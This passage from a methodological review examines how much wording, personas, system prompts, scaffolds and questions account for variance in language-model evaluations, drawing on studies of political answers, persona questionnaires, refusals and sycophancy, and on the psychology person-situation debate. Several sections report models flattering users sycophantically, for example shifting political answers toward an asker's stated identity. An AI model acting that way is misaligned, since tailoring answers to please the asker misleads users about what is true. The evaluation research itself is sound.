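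Priest specified this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers only Jev. But the study also includes decisions by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and persona had small average effects on all three models. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated and higher-status people received slightly more generous outcomes, but the rate of payments never differed by more than half a percentage point. Individual decisions were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about payment 2.6–6.3% of the time.

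The facts of a complaint affected the outcome far more than its style. Priest compared versions of a complaint that added a documented bank error with versions that blamed the customer. The difference in outcome was 49 to 387 times the largest gap between personas for the same model.

Rewriting every complaint in one plain style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps by about 90% but did not make its individual decisions noticeably more consistent. One plausible reason is that the plain version is another paraphrase.

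### When is a rewording still the same question?

The wording component is only meaningful if all the wordings of a question ask the same thing. Suppose a perfectly consistent model complies with half of a set of requests and refuses the rest. If 5% of the rewordings accidentally change a request enough to warrant the opposite response, wording will seem to account for 19% of the variance.

Researchers define equivalent prompts in different ways. Sclar and colleagues wrote a formal grammar that lets spacing, punctuation, capitals and numbering change but keeps the words, which rules out paraphrases. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) allows any variation that preserves the user's intent, which is closer to ordinary usage but harder to check. *Brittlebench* counts an altered question as equivalent if its correct answer is the same and no necessary information is missing.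 In a check by a judge model, only five of 2,400 altered questions failed this test. In one kind of failure, splitting the words "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

An answer key can't always show whether two versions of a question differ only in wording. "I'm sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" has the same correct answer as the plain question, but a test of sycophancy would vary the added opinion on purpose. Requests for advice or for dangerous information often have no single correct answer. For these, a tester can ask whether a careful expert would respond to both versions in the same way and for the same reasons. Changing "get rid of a wasp nest" to "remove a wasp nest" passes this test, but adding "without my neighbor noticing" fails because it suggests a different purpose.

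Some of the variants in published studies would probably fail this test. One persona in Schwager and colleagues' study sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, but in a supposedly equivalent version she has "financial struggles" and is under economic pressure. Only one of their five instructions tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, which could easily change how strongly the persona affects the answers. The researchers regard the instructions as equivalent almost by definition, but differences between them had some of the largest effects in the study.

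A small change in the wording of a survey question can also affect its reliability. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* at first asked about "the role of God", because one model had refused to answer the original question about how important God is. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten. With the original wording, it was the sixth least reliable.

Checking rewrites with a language model helps, but the result depends on the checker. Priest had two models compare rewritten complaints with the originals. Both caught at least 98% of the changes he had made deliberately. On the ordinary rewrites, Claude Opus 5.5 found a fact change that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. They agreed only slightly more often than chance about which rewrites had changed a fact. Even without the rewrites that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini made different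 decisions about payment on two versions of the same complaint 94% as often as before, so most of the inconsistency probably came from the wording itself.

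## How much comes from the system prompt or persona?

Published estimates range from under 4% to over 90%. The studies behind these figures measured political opinions, reported symptoms, choices in difficult situations and the similarity of texts. They did not split up the variance in refusals, harmful answers or sycophancy, but the reasons their results conflict apply to any behavior.

### The conflicting results

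In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a political questionnaire of 70 statements. Each model answered it ten times under each of 13 system prompts, for a total of 63,700 answers. Twelve prompts assigned an ideological persona, such as a hardline authoritarian or a revolutionary leftist, and one assigned none. The system prompt explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model explained less than 3% on either axis, and the interaction between model and system prompt explained 8% and 5%.

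In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite result with similar questionnaires. They also compared seven models, but they assigned no personas and varied only the phrase that introduced each statement, using ten versions such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". The choice of model explained at least 90% of the variance on eight of nine political axes and 73% on the ninth, while the phrase explained at most 2% on any axis.

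Personas defined by ADHD symptoms gave results much like those of the political personas. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play a person with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. The models then filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, and the persona explained 92.3% of the variance in their scores. Each model also wrote a story about its workday, which three judge models rated for symptoms without seeing the persona. The persona explained 89.5% of the variance in those ratings.

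Personas mattered far less in *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which had language models play police officers and choose among six reasonable actions in each of many scenarios. Each action represented a different personality trait, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. The persona explained 3.75% of the variance in these choices and the scenario explained 38.93%. The remaining 57.32% was residual variance.

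In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied whether the owner of a system prompt could recognize a stolen copy from a model's answers. They ran four models on questions from eight benchmarks, with three system prompts for each benchmark: an original, a paraphrase and a prompt for a different task in the same field. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in how similar the answers were, averaged over seven benchmarks because the eighth had loaded the wrong data. The share was 1.7% on MMLU and 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

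| Study | What the researchers varied | Score they analyzed | Share of system prompt or persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bućan and colleagues | 13 system prompts, 7 models | Whole questionnaire | 88–93% |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | 4 ADHD conditions, 3 wordings, 7 models | Whole questionnaire, or a rated story | 90–92% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 system prompts per benchmark | Similarity of answers to a question | 24% |
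| Yost and colleagues | Police personas and scenarios | Most common of five choices in a scenario | 3.75% |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | 10 introductory phrases, 7 models | Whole questionnaire | No personas |

### How far apart the personas are

The ADHD study shows most clearly how the choice of personas affects the result, because it reports an average and a standard deviation for every condition. On the questionnaire's 0-to-36 scale, the models averaged 1.2 with the low-symptom persona, 14.7 without a persona, 18.5 with the moderate-symptom persona and 29.0 with the high-symptom persona.

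The published figures imply that the persona would have explained 98% of the variance if the researchers had compared only the low and high personas, with equal numbers of conversations. If they had compared only the moderate persona with no persona, it would have explained 17%. The models and their answers would have been the same in both cases.

The ADHD personas also described the symptoms that the questionnaire covered, so the 92% share mostly shows that the models followed a direct instruction. The police personas gave the models little indication of which action to choose. Each combined demographic details, one of eight policing styles and a scene written like a police memoir.

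Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their system prompts explain a large share of the variation in scores partly because they wrote the personas to span the whole ideological space. They argue that this design does not account for the small share explained by the choice of model. If one model had firmly resisted the personas, its scores would have stayed the same while the others' changed, and the choice of model would have explained much more. In a follow-up test that explicitly allowed refusals, DeepSeek refused only 5 of 420 times.

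The reply shows convincingly that personas changed the answers of all seven models. But the models also differed from one another, even though the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave the neutral answer to 81.6% of the statements and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 6.4%. The share for the choice of model is small partly because the personas made the total variance so large.

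The same models could produce both political results. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 5 points between models, 0.5 between introductory phrases and 30 between ideological personas. If we ignore interactions and chance, the choice of model would account for 99% of the variance in a study that varied models and phrases, but only 2.7% in one that varied models and personas.

Bućan and colleagues also tested a system prompt that was about as long as their most extreme personas but had no political content. It moved DeepSeek's scores by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for four extreme personas. Because variance depends on squared distances, the personas' effect on variance is roughly 90 times as large. If the study had used only nonpolitical system prompts, the system prompt could have accounted for a very small share of the variance on the same questionnaire.

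Weak personas may also explain why user personas accounted for only 1.6% of the variance within a complaint in Priest's study. Only the style of the text showed who was writing, and two rewrites for different personas were on average just 1.1% further apart than two rewrites for the same persona, so the models had little to respond to.

### Single answers and averages

The unit of analysis can change a component's share of the variance as much as the choice of personas can. Suppose the variance components for single answers are 1 for the question, 0.5 for the interaction between persona and question, and 1 for sampling. One tester chooses very different personas, with a variance of 9, and another chooses similar ones, with a variance of 0.09.

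For single answers, the persona shares are:

9 / (9 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) = 78%

0.09 / (0.09 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) = 3.5%

Now suppose the second tester asks 70 questions under every persona and analyzes each persona's average. The question component cancels because all the personas get the same questions, and averaging divides the interaction and sampling components by 70:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.5/70 + 1/70) = 81%

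The share rose from 3.5% to 81% with no change in the model or the personas. For the first tester, averaging raises the share from 78% to 99.8%.

Three of the studies analyzed totals of this kind. Sakhawat and colleagues used the questionnaires' official scores, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used the total of 12 items. Bućan and colleagues must also have analyzed scores for the whole questionnaire, because the system prompt, the model and their interaction leave only about 1% of the variance unexplained. If they had analyzed single answers, the unexplained variance would also have included the differences among the 70 statements and the full sampling variance at a temperature of 0.7.

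The system prompt's share would have been lower for single answers than for the economic score. If 20 equally weighted statements determined the score, the sampling variance of one answer would be about 20 times that of the score, and the system prompt's share would fall from 88% to about 74%, even before counting differences among the statements.

Yost and colleagues came closest to analyzing single answers. They drew five answers for each combination of persona and scenario and kept the most common one, which removes part of the sampling variance but none of the differences between scenarios. They also averaged each persona's choices over many scenarios to get trait scores, which had a reliability above 0.86 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across repeated runs. The persona therefore poorly predicts what the model will do in one scenario, although a persona's average over the same set of scenarios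 hardly changes from run to run.

Averaging also explains how Chen and colleagues could detect copied system prompts from modest differences in the answers. A single question gave the right verdict 78.6% of the time. By their calculation, a majority vote over 25 questions would be right more than 99.9% of the time if the questions are independent.

Stable differences between people also account for only a small share of the variation in their single answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzed a survey in which people answered the same questions on two occasions. Excluding differences between questions, stable differences between people made up 6.4% of the variance. Another 54.8% came from lasting differences in how each person answered particular questions, and 37.5% from changes that did not last. Excluding the scenario from the police study's total in the same way gives a persona share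 of 6.1%. The close match is probably a coincidence, since the questions and scoring were so different. But the survey result suggests that a share of a few percent is not evidence that a model ignores its persona.

Shares of variance can also make modest effects look negligible, because variance squares them. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for how models reinforce users' one-sided attachments, points out that a component with a small share can still have a standard deviation that is a sizable fraction of the residual standard deviation. This is true of the police personas, whose standard deviation was 0.30, about a quarter of the residual 1.17.

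### What the score measures

Two measures of the same behavior can give very different shares. In the ADHD study, comparing only the moderate persona with no persona gives the persona a share of 17% on the questionnaire, but would give 84% on the judges' ratings of the stories. The shares differ because models without a persona reported moderate symptoms on the questionnaire, much like models with the moderate persona, but showed hardly any in their stories.

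The figure for police personas may depend on an arbitrary numbering of the six traits. For a related analysis, Yost and colleagues numbered the traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order, from agreeableness to openness. They probably used the same numbers for this figure, because applying them to the average rates at which the personas chose each trait gives a total variance of 2.37, almost the same as the 2.40 in the published split. If so, a switch from agreeableness to openness counts 25 times as much as a switch from agreeableness to conscientiousness, and listing the traits in another order would change all the shares. Analyzing each trait separately, as chosen or not chosen, would avoid this problem.

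The score in Chen and colleagues' study compares whole texts, so it reflects tone and layout as well as content. When they added one instruction to write in a formal academic tone, their method could barely recognize a copied system prompt on one benchmark with short answers. Its success measure fell from 0.978 to 0.547, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A system prompt could therefore have a large share in this kind of analysis without changing what the model is willing to do. It could also have a small share despite changing what the model is willing to do, since a refusal and a helpful reply may use many of the same words.

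*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that whether persona or the underlying model mattered more depended on the measure. In its simulations, language-model agents wrote posts and commented on them. Persona seemed to matter more when the researchers counted all the connections an agent attracted, mostly because some personas posted more. The model mattered more when they counted connections per post.

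### Factors that stayed the same or went unanalyzed

Holding a factor constant gives the other factors larger shares of the variance. Sakhawat and colleagues changed almost nothing except the model. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, one of their questionnaires, the introductory phrase explained about 0.5% of the variance, compared with about 0.4% expected from chance alone.

Bućan and colleagues say their results conflict with that study because they varied the persona, while Sakhawat and colleagues varied the wording of the questionnaire. This is broadly right, but Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the introduction, using ten nearly identical versions. They left the statements unchanged because rewording a standardized questionnaire can make its scores invalid, so their result doesn't cover wording in general. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), another study of political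 bias, found that language, instruction phrasing and answer format each added statistically significant variance for most models.

Sakhawat and colleagues also kept the asker the same. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models identical political questions and changed only the asker's stated identity. All six leaned left by default, but their answers shifted considerably when the asker was identified as a conservative Republican. If Sakhawat and colleagues had varied the asker's identity, the choice of model would probably have explained less of the variation in answers.

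Which models a study includes matters in the same way as which personas it includes. In Sakhawat and colleagues' comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 3.0 on the economic axis, to the right of center, while the other six models scored between −2.5 and −6.3. Grok accounts for about 73% of the variance between models on that axis. Without it, this variance would fall by about four-fifths, but the choice of model would still explain about 96% of the total variance because so little else varied.

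When personas vary as well, the shares can depend on which models are included. In the simulations with posts and comments, the model's share rose from 10.2% to 31.7% when the researchers mixed four models instead of two, and the persona's share fell from 8.6% to 5.6%. Most of the increase came from one model, gpt-oss, which behaved differently from the others.

Some studies vary a factor but leave it out of the analysis. Chen and colleagues asked up to 250 questions per benchmark but analyzed only the effect of the system prompt, so differences between questions counted as unexplained variance and lowered the system prompt's share. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared differences between personas only with differences between repeats, using seven features of writing style. Personas explained an average of 50.5% of the variance for Qwen3-4B and 16.6% for MiniMax-M2-Her. The method was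 the same for both, so even a carefully defined persona share may not apply to another model.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues left all interactions out of their analysis. One version of their system prompts described the persona with numbers on a rating scale instead of in words. This lowered the average questionnaire score for the moderate persona from 21.1 to 15.1 but raised it for the high one from 28.2 to 30.1. These opposite effects partly cancel in the overall effect of wording, which was 0.5%, and the rest goes into the residual. The researchers interpret the residual of 6.8% as fluctuation between conversations, but it also includes differences in how models and wordings express each persona. For example, Claude's scores for the moderate persona had a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 4.0 for all the models together.

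The residual in the police study also mixes chance with interactions between persona and scenario, so Yost and colleagues call 3.75% a lower bound on the influence of personas. They argue that the residual isn't just noise, because only 5.3% of the sets of five answers had a tie for the most common choice. But ties are a poor test of consistency. If a model chose one action 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, five answers could never produce a tie, yet the less likely action would be the most common in about 32% of sets. The residual could therefore contain a lot of chance variation. To find out how much, the researchers would have to analyze the five answers separately.

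### Fixed or random personas

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues treated the ADHD conditions as fixed, and the models and wordings as random. Treating the conditions as fixed makes sense because the researchers chose specific levels of severity rather than sampling them from a population. Treating them as random would have raised the persona's share only slightly, from about 92% to 94%, so this choice explains very little of the gap between these studies.

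Whether personas are treated as fixed or random affects what a share means. A fixed-effects result of 92% describes the three ADHD personas and the condition without one, and can't be extended to a doctor persona or a customer-service prompt. Bućan and colleagues' 12 personas are also best treated as fixed, since the researchers laid them out in a grid of four directions and three levels of intensity. The police personas are closer to a random sample because Yost and colleagues drew their demographic details from a large artificial roster, but they represent computer-generated police officers, not system prompts in general.

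Messing adds that the effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method, shrinks only when the tester averages over several designs.

Treating only a few personas as a random sample gives a very uncertain estimate of how much behavior varies between personas. *CoMPASS* used four and cautions that its estimate is imprecise as a result. If persona effects follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval based on four personas runs from about a third of the estimated variance to 14 times that variance, even when the tester knows each persona's average exactly.

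### Choosing system prompts that represent real deployments

To measure how much system prompts matter in practice, a tester must first decide which products the result should cover. A company with three products can test the system prompts those products use, but a model developer that wants a result for all its customers needs a sample of the customers' system prompts.

The sample should reflect how often people encounter each system prompt. In the earlier example of the poem and the capital, the plain assistant and the warm companion counted equally, and the system prompt explained 9.4% of the variance. If 95% of conversations used the plain assistant and 5% the companion, the system prompt would explain only 2.2%, although the companion would be just as sycophantic as before. A developer can get the right proportions by randomly sampling conversations from its own traffic, if its privacy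 rules allow this, and using their system prompts.

Outside researchers usually can't do this. Chen and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze and Dify as platforms where people offer applications based on system prompts. A researcher could pick applications at random from such a platform, within categories such as tutoring, customer service and companionship, and ask their owners for the system prompts. But a prompt often distinguishes a product from its competitors, so many owners will want to keep theirs secret, and those who share them may not be typical. Without the real prompt, the researcher can write one from the application's public description, but should report those results separately.

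Some system prompts are generated by software. Bućan and colleagues note that a platform can generate a user's profile from earlier conversations and then optimize it automatically. If the products of interest work this way, the sample should include such profiles. It should also include conversations without a system prompt, in proportion to how common they are.

A system prompt can change behavior that it doesn't mention, so it would be a mistake to pick only prompts that mention the behavior under study, as the ADHD and political studies did. In a follow-up experiment, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas with views on economics and government but none on social questions. The models' scores on the society axis still differed by 32 to 62 points out of 100 between these personas, depending on the model. A tester should choose the prompts before seeing their effects and shouldn't drop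 those that look irrelevant. Several paraphrases of one system prompt should count as wordings of that prompt, not as separate deployments.

Extreme system prompts need a separate test, because a representative sample will contain few of them, and perhaps none written to cause harm. Mixing a few into a sample of ordinary prompts would produce a share that describes neither group. Bućan and colleagues describe their study as a stress test, and its 88–93% figure is most useful as evidence of how far a determined operator can move a model's answers.

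## How much depends on the pairing of system prompt and question?

A system prompt can change the answers to every question in a test and still have no average effect. Suppose a tester compares a plain assistant with one told to answer as a hospital pharmacist. The tester asks both assistants two questions, one about the highest safe dose of a painkiller and one about how to open a jammed door lock. The table shows how often the model refuses.

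| System prompt | Painkiller | Lock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Pharmacist | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The pharmacist prompt lowers the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on the question that belongs to the job and raises it by 40 on the one that doesn't. These changes cancel out on average, so the system prompt by itself accounts for none of the variance, and a company that looked only at the averages would think the two prompts were interchangeable. The interaction between prompt and question accounts for 17% of the variance in single answers, the question by itself for 4% and chance for 79%.

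Statisticians call this a crossover interaction. The earlier interaction between the companion prompt and the poem was milder because that prompt raised sycophancy on both questions, though by different amounts. When effects differ only in size, the same system prompt is better for every question, but when they cross, the choice depends on what users ask.

### Differences in size depend on the scale

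Suppose a system prompt raises the rate of some behavior from 5% to 15% on one question and from 50% to 60% on another. Both effects are 10 percentage points, so there is no interaction on the probability scale. But the prompt multiplies the odds by 3.4 on the first question and by 1.5 on the second, so there is an interaction in log-odds. There can also be an interaction on the probability scale but not in log-odds, as with the earlier prompt that multiplied the odds by about seven on every question.

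A crossover remains whether refusals are measured as probabilities or log-odds, because log-odds go up whenever the probability goes up. On both scales, the pharmacist prompt lowers refusals on one question and raises them on the other. Without an interaction, its effect would have to be in the same direction on both questions.

Differences in the size of an effect are especially hard to interpret near 0% and 100%, because these limits can shrink an effect, though they can't reverse it. A prompt that multiplies the odds by four raises a rate of 50% to 80%, but a rate of 84% only to about 95%. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried to make models more or less sycophantic by adding representations of various roles to their internal activity. One model's sycophancy rate was already 84%, so conformist roles had little room to raise it.

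A single multiplier sometimes explains most of what looks like a complicated set of interactions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, shifted the log-odds of one answer over another in seven small open-weight models, before and after training. If training had only made each model more responsive to personas, one multiplier per model would describe the change.

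In the model OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the persona effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task type, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three task types, a pattern that a single multiplier for all combinations can't produce. Yet giving each combination its own multiplier reduced the typical prediction error on new questions only from 1.05 to 1.01 in log-odds. Measured in percentage points of explained variation, this was the largest improvement among the seven models. This is an interaction between training and persona attribute, so it doesn't show how much a system prompt's effect varies by question.

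### How repeats separate an interaction from chance

Any table of observed rates will show some interaction, because chance alone makes the cells uneven. A second answer in each cell can separate real interaction from chance. Suppose a model rates the word "knife" as more masculine than its usual ratings and other models' ratings of the word would predict. If that was chance, its next rating of "knife" is as likely to fall below the expected value as above it. If the next rating is also high, and the same happens with many other words, the model does treat particular words differently. Multiplying the two deviations in each cell and averaging the products over all cells estimates the interaction variance, because independent chance errors cancel out.

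In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) applied this logic to ten open-weight models' ratings of 107,083 words on 14 scales, including how positive, how concrete and how masculine or feminine each word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale at temperature 1, giving about 74.9 million ratings. They then fitted the crossed random-effects model described earlier to the ratings on each scale, with language models in place of system prompts and words in place of questions.

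On average, the word explained 32.1% of the variance and the interaction 16.9%. The interaction's share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. To check whether chance could have produced these figures, the researchers simulated ratings with no interaction and analyzed them the same way. The interaction's estimated share stayed below 0.033%.

If each model had rated each word only once, the interaction would have merged with the residual, as it did in the study of police personas. Repeats also made the interaction much easier to measure than the models' general tendencies to rate high or low. With ten models and 107,083 words, the interaction has more than 960,000 degrees of freedom, compared with nine for those tendencies.

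All five repeats used the same instructions, so a model's odd reading of an instruction would also count as an interaction. Such readings probably don't explain the whole interaction. Each scale had its own instructions, yet Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well from its own deviations on the other 13 as from other models' deviations. The study did not vary the system prompt, so the 16.9% is not an estimate for pairs of system prompt and question.

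### Ten personas in three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, come closer to studying that pairing. They built three text games in which a language model investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a jewel theft. The games share four stages and four types of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. Only the story changes, apart from small differences such as the number of characters. The researchers ran three models with ten personas on seven scenarios per game, three times each, for 1,890 sessions in total. The personas describe styles of learning, such as "methodical" or "sociable".

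For each session, they measured the share of actions of each type. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona. GPT-4o, for example, spent 29% of its actions talking in the disease game but only 6% in the computer game. The difference was smaller for moving around, and for the Llama model the persona explained slightly more of the variance than the story did (25% against 21%). An analysis in log-odds gave similar or larger ratios, so the story's larger effect doesn't depend on the scale.

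Yet within a single story, persona explained as much as 64% of the variance (in the computer game), and some personas solved every case in a game while others solved none. Persona's share can be larger within one story because differences between stories no longer count toward the total variance, and the interaction between persona and story is counted as part of the persona component.

Suppose the story accounts for 60% of the overall variance, the persona for 5%, their interaction for 15% and the residual for 20%. The story explains 12 times as much as the persona. Within one story, though, the persona explains 20 of the remaining 40 points, or 50%, because its effect there includes the interaction. If there were no interaction and the residual were 35%, the persona would explain 5 of the 40 points, or 12.5%. Wang and colleagues don't report the interaction's share, so it's unclear how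 much of the 64% comes from the interaction.

Their other results suggest the interaction is substantial. They compared each persona with the average of all ten in the same game, which removes the story's general effect, and then correlated these differences between games. A correlation of 1 would mean a persona shifted behavior in the same way in every story. The sociable persona averaged 0.44 over the three models, and the big-picture persona averaged −0.13. The confident persona scored 0.73 with the Llama model but −0.15 with gpt-oss, so how consistent a persona's effect is also depends on the model. Some of this spread is chance, since shuffling the persona labels gave correlations above 0.33 about one time in twenty.

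A persona carried over better between games when its description named a concrete action. The sociable persona "prefers learning through conversation", and talking is possible in every game. When the researchers replaced such phrases with abstract ones like "dialogic sense-making", the persona's correlation between games fell from 0.22 to 0.01 with GPT-4o. The abstract version also had less effect on talking in all three games, perhaps because it is harder to understand.

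In the same study, a program trained to recognize the personas in one game was right 31.9% of the time in that game but only 10.4% of the time in another, where guessing would give 10%. The drop reflects the new story's general effect as well as the interaction between persona and story. The program often mistook that general effect for a persona. After training on the computer game, it labeled 96.7% of sessions in the disease game as the sociable persona, because all the personas talk more there.

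The comparison also uses only three stories, against ten personas. Wang and colleagues argue that this favors the persona, since a factor with fewer levels would usually explain less. They are right about the direction, but three stories are too few to estimate well how much stories vary in general. If story effects follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for their variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. For ten personas, the range is from about half to 3.3 times. The ratio of 5 to 31 describes these particular stories and learning styles, and a set of more extreme personas could easily have changed it.

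Even direct orders worked differently in different stories. When the researchers told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, it took more actions of that type in eight of nine combinations of order and game. The exception was the order to run tests in the jewel-theft game, which had no effect. The researchers suggest that testing was already at its limit in that game. Tests made up less than a fifth of actions, so the limit may have come from the rule that a player can use each source only once per stage.

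### One scaffold, opposite effects on two models

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied a different interaction, between the language model and its scaffold. A scaffold is software that calls a model several times to complete a task, for example by having it criticize and revise its first answer. Gringras ran six models directly and with three scaffolds, on four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, refusals and sycophancy. After exclusions, 60,112 evaluations remained, each marked safe or unsafe.

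| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Interaction of model and benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Interaction of scaffold and benchmark | 1.5% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because some combinations are missing. The benchmark's share is large partly because each benchmark defines "safe" differently. Models called directly scored 90.8% on the bias questions and 33.8% on the sycophancy questions. The residual includes chance, differences between questions within a benchmark, and any effect of a scaffold on particular questions. The design can't separate the last two from chance because it has only one answer per combination.

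Some scaffolds have large effects even though the scaffold share is only 0.5%. The map-reduce scaffold has the model split a task into sub-questions, answer them separately and combine the results. It lowered the safety score by 7.3 points on average. It lowered the score on the misconceptions benchmark by 19.3 points but raised the score for refusals by 8.4.

The sycophancy benchmark has the clearest case of an effect that reverses between models. Map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4 on the same questions. The average change across the five models tested on these questions was only 0.4 points.

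The published rates also show that such a crossover can account for only a small share of the variance. In a comparison of direct calls and map-reduce on these questions, the interaction of model and scaffold accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in single answers, and the scaffold's average effect accounts for less than 0.01%. The interaction's share is small because the other three models changed by less than five points and because individual yes-or-no answers vary so much.

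This interaction is between model and scaffold, not system prompt and question. Each scaffold also has its own internal prompts, so the study can't separate the effect of those prompts from the effect of the repeated calls.

Changes in question format also contribute. The benchmark's sycophancy questions are multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it created sub-questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked 70 sycophancy questions in both formats, and the open-ended versions scored 19.6 points higher on average. The gap was 32.9 points for Opus 4.6, 14.3 for Llama 4 and 2.9 for GPT-5.2. Some of the gap comes from differences in scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge model graded the open-ended ones.

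On the bias and misconceptions benchmarks, putting the options back into the sub-questions recovered 40–91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Gringras did not repeat this check on the sycophancy questions. Missing options alone are unlikely to explain the drop in Opus 4.6's score there, since that model did much better without options in the other experiment.

Another possible cause is what the sub-questions mention. Opus 4.6's sub-questions referred to the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4's. Opus 4.6 gave a non-sycophantic final answer 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned the user's views and 46.0% of the time when they didn't. But the models chose what to mention, and they may have mentioned the user's views mainly on questions that invite sycophantic answers anyway.

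Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over all benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the five models with complete data, treating benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets. The relative coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from worthless to quite good. The estimate is low mainly because models that do well on one benchmark often do less well on another. Without the sycophancy questions, it rises to 0.58, though the interval still starts at zero. Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

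### The same dispute about people

Psychologists spent decades arguing over a similar division, with people in place of system prompts and situations in place of questions. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that people behave too inconsistently for broad personality traits to explain much. He noted that the correlation between a trait score and behavior, or between a person's behavior in two situations, rarely exceeded 0.30 or 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 explains 16% of the variance. Many readers concluded that situations mattered more than personality.

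Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt had already tried to split the variance directly. Their questionnaire, the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness, asked people how strongly they would have each of several reactions in various situations. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) describes a "strange combination" of results, in which the inventory had a reliability of 0.95 but differences between people explained only 5% of the variance.

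Averaging can explain both figures. Suppose differences between people make up 5% of the variance in single responses, and each person's own reactions to individual items, plus chance, make up another 40%. Averaging over 150 items reduces that 40% to about 0.27%, so the reliability is 5 / (5 + 0.27), or 0.95.

The 1975 paper objects to including the variance from situations and kinds of reaction in the total. Nearly everyone would be more anxious on a cliff edge than at a picnic, but that doesn't show how much people differ from one another. Adding a more frightening situation to the questionnaire would lower the person's share of the variance without changing anyone's personality. *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness* adds that the inventory's situations and reactions were not randomly selected, which affects the results. Both objections apply equally to a persona's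 share of the variance in a test whose questions vary widely.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer answered Mischel in 1983 by measuring the effects of situations in the same way as those of traits. They converted the situational effects in classic experiments on obedience, helping and attitude change into correlations. The correlations ranged in size from 0.36 to 0.42, about the same as Mischel's supposed ceiling for personality. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, Funder adds that a later review found an average correlation of only 0.21 for situational effects in social psychology. He also notes that a correlation of 0.40 is enough to predict which of two equally likely outcomes will occur 70% of the time.

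Funder also notes that consistency can mean either behaving the same way in every situation or keeping the same rank relative to other people. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a line at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the line too. The variance component for the situation is then large, and the one for the interaction between person and situation is small. A system prompt that makes a model more cautious on every question is consistent in the second sense, even if refusal rates vary greatly between questions.

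By the 1970s, Endler and others were promoting interactionism, the view that behavior depends on how a particular person responds to a particular situation. *Personality and Social Psychology* (Krahé, 1992) concludes that neither side won the original argument, and complains that interactionists still lacked a systematic account of situations. William Fleeson later proposed describing a trait as a distribution of behavior. A person may be shy one day and bold the next, while their average over many days stays much the same. The equivalent for a system prompt would be to report both its average effect and how much its effects vary across questions.

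Researchers have to test people twice to separate their lasting reactions to particular situations from passing changes, as in the survey analyzed by *Item-Mean Surrogates*. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts from different communities by each of 1,667 Reddit users and scored them on 26 psychological scales. They attribute 72–74% of the variance to differences within the same person, and interpret this as the effect of context.

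They argue that the within-person variance is not just noise, partly because two scoring methods gave similar shares. But the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, which suggests a lot of noise. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) reanalyzed the same users and found that stable differences between people explained only about 1–2% of the variance in five major personality traits, instead of 26–28%. Because there is only one post per person in each community, neither analysis can separate the effects of context and chance in the remaining variance.

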